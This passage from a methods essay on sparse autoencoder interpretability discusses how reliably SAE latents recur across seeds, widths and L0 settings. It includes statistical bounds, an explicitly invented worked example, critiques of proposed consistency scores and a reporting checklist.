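If the result is a number, such as a count or a benchmark score, a short calculation separates the two effects. Suppose a researcher counts latents for legal terms at one width, using three seeds at each L0.

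| L0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 60 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| 180 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 23 |

Within each row the variance is 4, so changing the seed moves the count by about 2 (the standard deviation). The variance of the three means is 37, but part of that also comes from the seeds, because an average over three runs is still noisy. With $R$ seeds per setting, the part due to the settings is approximately

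$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{means}) - \frac{\text{seed variance}}{R} = 37 - \frac{4}{3} \approx 35.7,$$

which is a standard deviation of about 6. L0 therefore matters about three times as much as the seed here, nearly all of it between 20 and 60. The difference between 22 and 23 is well within the noise. With a single seed per setting, the researcher could have seen 24 at an L0 of 60 and 21 at 180, and reported a decline that doesn't exist.

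Three settings give only a rough estimate of the variance, so the calculation should accompany the table, not replace it. For whole dictionaries, the seed baseline described earlier serves the same purpose.

### What a few seeds can prove

Suppose a latent from an exploratory run reappears in all of $n$ new runs at the same setting. If its true reappearance probability is $p$, this happens with probability $p^n$. Any value of $p$ for which $p^n$ is below 0.05 is hard to reconcile with the result, so with 95% confidence

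$$p \ge 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| New runs, all with a match | Reappearance probability is at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 0.81 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Three matches in three reruns are therefore compatible with a latent that would be absent from most runs. Showing that the probability is at least 0.9 takes 29 matches in 29 reruns, or 45 in 46 if one has no match. Few researchers can do this many reruns for every setting, and few claims need them. But a paper with three reruns should say "found in all three reruns" rather than call the latent "stable" without giving the number.

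The bound applies only to a latent chosen before the reruns. The bound no longer holds if a researcher picks a latent because it matched in all three reruns. Among 1,000 latents that each have a 0.3 probability of reappearing in a rerun, about 27 would match in all three by chance.

Pooling runs from several settings gives a tighter bound, but only on the average across those settings. If a latent appears in three of three runs at each of three widths, we can be 95% confident that its reappearance probability averages at least 0.72 over those widths. This holds even if the probability differs between widths, because for a given average, nine matches are most likely when all three probabilities are equal. For any one width, the bound is still only 0.37.

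Plascencia's paper reports 20 runs at each of ten settings, and no run recovered the full dictionary. The chance of recovery at each setting is therefore below about 14%, with 95% confidence. Pooling all 200 runs lowers the bound to 1.5%, which he labels descriptive because the settings differ. Recovery at one of the settings could still be several times more likely than 1.5%.

### A worked example

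In this invented example, a researcher has found a latent for court cases in an exploratory run and wants to know whether it depends on the settings. She trains 27 new BatchTopK SAEs, one for each combination of three widths, three L0 levels and three seeds. She will accept the claim that the latent appears throughout this range if at least eight of the nine runs at every L0 contain a match.

| Width | L0 = 20 | L0 = 60 | L0 = 180 |
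|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 32,768 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 65,536 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All widths | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The latent appears in 21 of 27 runs, or 78%, but this total doesn't show that its appearance depends on L0. A reader who sees only the total will probably conclude that the latent is fairly robust and that about one run in five misses it at random. That would be true of a latent that depended on the seed and appeared in seven of nine runs at each L0.

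The total also depends on which settings the researcher included. It might well have been 27 of 27 with L0 values of 60, 100 and 180, and would probably have been below half with 10, 20 and 60. The pooled share estimates the chance of finding the latent at a setting drawn at random from her grid, but hardly anyone chooses SAE settings that way.

Chance is a poor explanation for the pattern at an L0 of 20. For each width and seed, she trained one SAE at every L0, which makes nine groups of three runs. In six groups, exactly one run lacks the latent, and it is always the run with an L0 of 20. If L0 made no difference, the run without the latent would be equally likely to be any of the three, so the probability of this result in all six groups would be $(1/3)^6 = 1/729$. She didn't predict which L0 would fail, which triples the probability to about 0.004.

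The apparent decline with width in the first column is much weaker evidence. If three matches fall at random among nine runs, they split into two, one and none across the three widths 64% of the time in some order, and 11% of the time in the order shown. She should print the column as it is and not mention a trend.

The paper should include the table and a sentence such as this one:

> We ran three seeds per setting at widths from 16,384 to 65,536. A latent matching the reference direction (decoder cosine of at least 0.7) appeared in all 9 runs at L0 values of 60 and 180, but in only 3 of 9 at an L0 of 20. The claim therefore failed our pass rule at an L0 of 20.

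She can still claim that the latent appears at L0 values of 60 and 180, where the evidence is good. But she narrowed the claim after seeing the results, and she should say so in the paper. A few new seeds at those two values would test the narrower claim properly.

It would also help to report the highest cosine in each of the six runs without a match. If the values are all around 0.67, the latent may be present in a slightly altered form, and the result depends on the threshold. If they are around 0.3, those SAEs have no similar direction.

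### Should every paper report a consistency score?

A sweep tests one claim at a time. More generally, Song and colleagues want every SAE paper to report how well its dictionary agrees with dictionaries trained from other seeds. They propose measuring agreement with the mean correlation coefficient described earlier (the average matched cosine between runs), preferably broken down by how often latents fire.

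Song and colleagues' case is partly practical. Labelling thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and the labels can't be reused if the next run produces different latents. When an SAE is trained on private data, outsiders can't check the explanations, so agreement between runs is one of the few signs that a latent isn't an accident of initialization. They also point out that many uses of SAEs, such as steering and removing unwanted knowledge, assume that the chosen latents are well defined.

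They also tested whether a high cosine means that two latents respond to similar things. They matched latents between two runs on Pythia-160M, had a language model explain each one, and then had a language model rate how similar the paired explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. This is reasonable support for using cosines, but each average covers only 20 pairs, and the top band is too broad to show whether a cosine of 0.7 is as good as one of 0.95.

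The breakdown by frequency seems the most useful part of the proposal. In the TopK SAEs, the average matched cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common. A single average of 0.80 would mislead someone studying a rare property.

Song and colleagues argue that SAEs can be highly consistent, though some researchers think full consistency is impossible and that SAEs are only useful decompositions. They add that even a merely useful decomposition is more valuable if its parts recur. They accept a single run for exploratory work, which others worry a stability requirement would hold back, but they want stability measured before anyone relies on a latent for claims about causes or safety. They also argue that stable latents matter even to those who care more about circuits, because a circuit built from unstable latents is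 hard to trust. They doubt that the field will fix the problem without a standard measure, because papers often don't report instability.

These replies make a persuasive case for measuring consistency, but they don't show that a high score should be the goal. Song and colleagues got the 0.80 from settings they selected for the highest agreement, so it is closer to a best case than to a typical SAE's score. If papers competed on the score, researchers could raise it with changes that make the dictionary worse, such as a very low $k$, or with a shared starting point, and the resulting agreement would be little evidence about the model.

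A low score is also ambiguous. In one of their synthetic tests, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. The average cosine was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs. They explain that a dictionary with spare latents can represent each feature well in several ways, and different runs end up with different ones. Part of the gap also comes from the measure, because the comparison with the true features averages over the best 80 pairs, while the comparison between runs averages over all 160.

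More importantly for a sweep, the score compares runs at the same setting. In the worked example, the court-case latent appeared in every run at an L0 of 60 but usually disappeared at 20, which a consistency score computed at 60 would not show. The score is worth reporting alongside explained variance and L0 as a description of the dictionary, but it can't replace a test across settings.

### What to do with a small budget

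Some checks require no training. Public collections of SAEs such as Gemma Scope cover several widths and L0 values, so a researcher can look for a latent in neighbouring SAEs within minutes. The main limitation is that a collection may use one seed throughout, as Gemma Scope does, in which case the comparison can't measure the seed's effect.

When compute allows only a few runs, changing one setting at a time gives the most information. A reasonable minimum is six new runs instead of 27: two reruns of the original setting with new seeds, and one run each with a lower L0, a higher L0, a narrower width and a wider width. If the latent is missing at one of the changed settings, the researcher should repeat that setting with another seed before concluding that the change removed it.

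This design varies width and L0 separately, so a latent that disappears only when the SAE is both wide and very sparse would pass every check. Researchers should therefore report that they didn't vary the two settings together.

Lim and colleagues offer a cheaper way to judge which latents are likely to recur, using only statistics from a single run. For each latent they compute six numbers:

- how often it fires
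- its average value when it fires
- its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary
- how much the reconstruction error rises when they remove it
- the length of its encoder direction
- its encoder constant

A logistic regression combines these into a score. Lim and colleagues needed several seeds for one model to fit it, because they had to know which latents recurred, but computing the score afterwards takes only one run. On Pythia-70M with $k=64$, it reached an AUROC of 0.869, well above the result for firing frequency alone. The score is useful for deciding which latents to study first, but too unreliable to support a claim about any particular one.

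How well the score works elsewhere depends on what changes.

| Test | AUROC | AUROC when fitted on the target's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| Pythia-70M to GPT-2 Small, rescaled | 0.772 | 0.823 |
| Pythia-70M to GPT-2 Small, not rescaled | 0.414 | 0.823 |

The last row is worse than guessing. Before combining the six statistics, Lim and colleagues subtract each one's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The effect of removing a latent varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, so it dominates the other statistics when scaled with Pythia's mean and standard deviation. Recomputing the means and standard deviations on GPT-2 fixes most of the problem and requires no extra seeds, but nothing would warn a user who skipped that step that the ranking was wrong.

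Training length also matters. A score fitted on SAEs trained for 50 million tokens reached only 0.697 on SAEs trained for a billion, and rescaling lowered it to 0.630. 15% of the labelled latents were stable in the early SAEs, compared with 76% in the later ones, so the score was fitted to a very different population.

For someone planning a sweep, the biggest gap is that Lim and colleagues didn't test whether a score fitted at one $k$ works at another. When they fitted it separately at each value, it did about as well at $k=128$ (0.863) as at 64 but much worse at 256 (0.708). They also excluded latents that fired too rarely or matched in only some reruns, which left 9,855 of 12,288 in the Pythia-160M test. The excluded latents include the borderline cases, where a prediction would be most useful. The score predicts recurrence with a new seed at the same setting, so it can't replace a run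 at a different L0.

### Cost, bad settings and shared errors

The most obvious objection to sweeps is the amount of compute they require. Training 27 SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute, although usually less than 27 times as much as training one, because researchers can run the studied model once and feed the same activations to every SAE. Sweeps on small models and synthetic data require much less. Plascencia trained 3,300 SAEs on 64-dimensional data in 29.5 GPU-hours, partly by training all 20 seeds for each setting together in one program.

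Shorter training runs can also save money when testing some claims. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token reference on both reconstruction and finding labelled properties with a single latent. A sweep that compares settings on those scores could use short runs, but they would be misleading for claims about individual latents, which take much longer to settle. A paper that presents a latent only as an interesting example may not need a sweep if it says the latent comes from one run.

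A sweep can also make a good result look fragile by including settings that nobody should use. Steegen and colleagues acknowledge that when one option is clearly the best, variation across the others is uninformative, but they insist on including every plausible option, not only the most plausible ones. Researchers can screen out bad settings with a rule that is unrelated to the claim and written before training. For example, they could exclude any setting where more than half of the latents are dead, which would have removed Lim and colleagues' SAEs with $k=256$.

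Whether to include an L0 of 20 is harder to decide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work suggests that it is too low for at least some layers, but people still use SAEs that are about as sparse. Researchers could defensibly leave it out if they disclose the exclusion, but if they do so after seeing that the latent disappears there, they also need to report the failed runs. Short and colleagues recommend documenting every combination that the researcher rejects and why, so that readers can judge the exclusions themselves.

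Over time, better theory should make sweeps smaller. In the psychology study, a clearer question about relationships would have cut the number of versions from 120 to 40. A reliable way to find the right L0 for a given model and width would likewise reduce the number of SAE settings to test.

All the runs in a sweep may share the same error, and adding more runs doesn't solve this. All of Plascencia's runs at a given setting ended with nearly the same loss, and none had found the true dictionary. If the SAE type, the training text or the matching rule is at fault, every run in the grid will have the same problem. A sweep can show that a result depends on one of the settings it varies. If the result holds at every setting tested, that rules out only those settings as the explanation.

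A claim about the model needs at least one check outside the sweep, such as a test on new labelled documents. Before claiming that a latent matches one of the model's own features, researchers should show that the method recovers known features in synthetic data with similar correlations and frequencies.

### A reporting checklist

- **Claim:** the exact claim, the range of settings it covers and the pass rule, with a note of anything that changed after training.
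- **Settings:** width, measured L0, penalty type and coefficient, auxiliary loss, share of dead latents and explained variance for every setting.
- **Data:** the studied model and layer, the training text and the number of tokens per run.
- **Seeds:** the number per setting, and whether the seed changes the data order as well as the initial weights.
- **Matching:** the rule, the threshold, which latents count and how many matches arise by chance.
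- **Results:** a table with one cell per setting, including failed runs, and no pooled percentage without it.
- **Seed baseline:** how much runs differ at the same setting.
- **Exclusions:** every setting left out, the reason, and whether the decision came before or after the results.
- **Outside check:** at least one test that doesn't rely on agreement between SAEs.
- **Files:** the code, seeds and trained dictionaries, so that others can apply a different matching rule.
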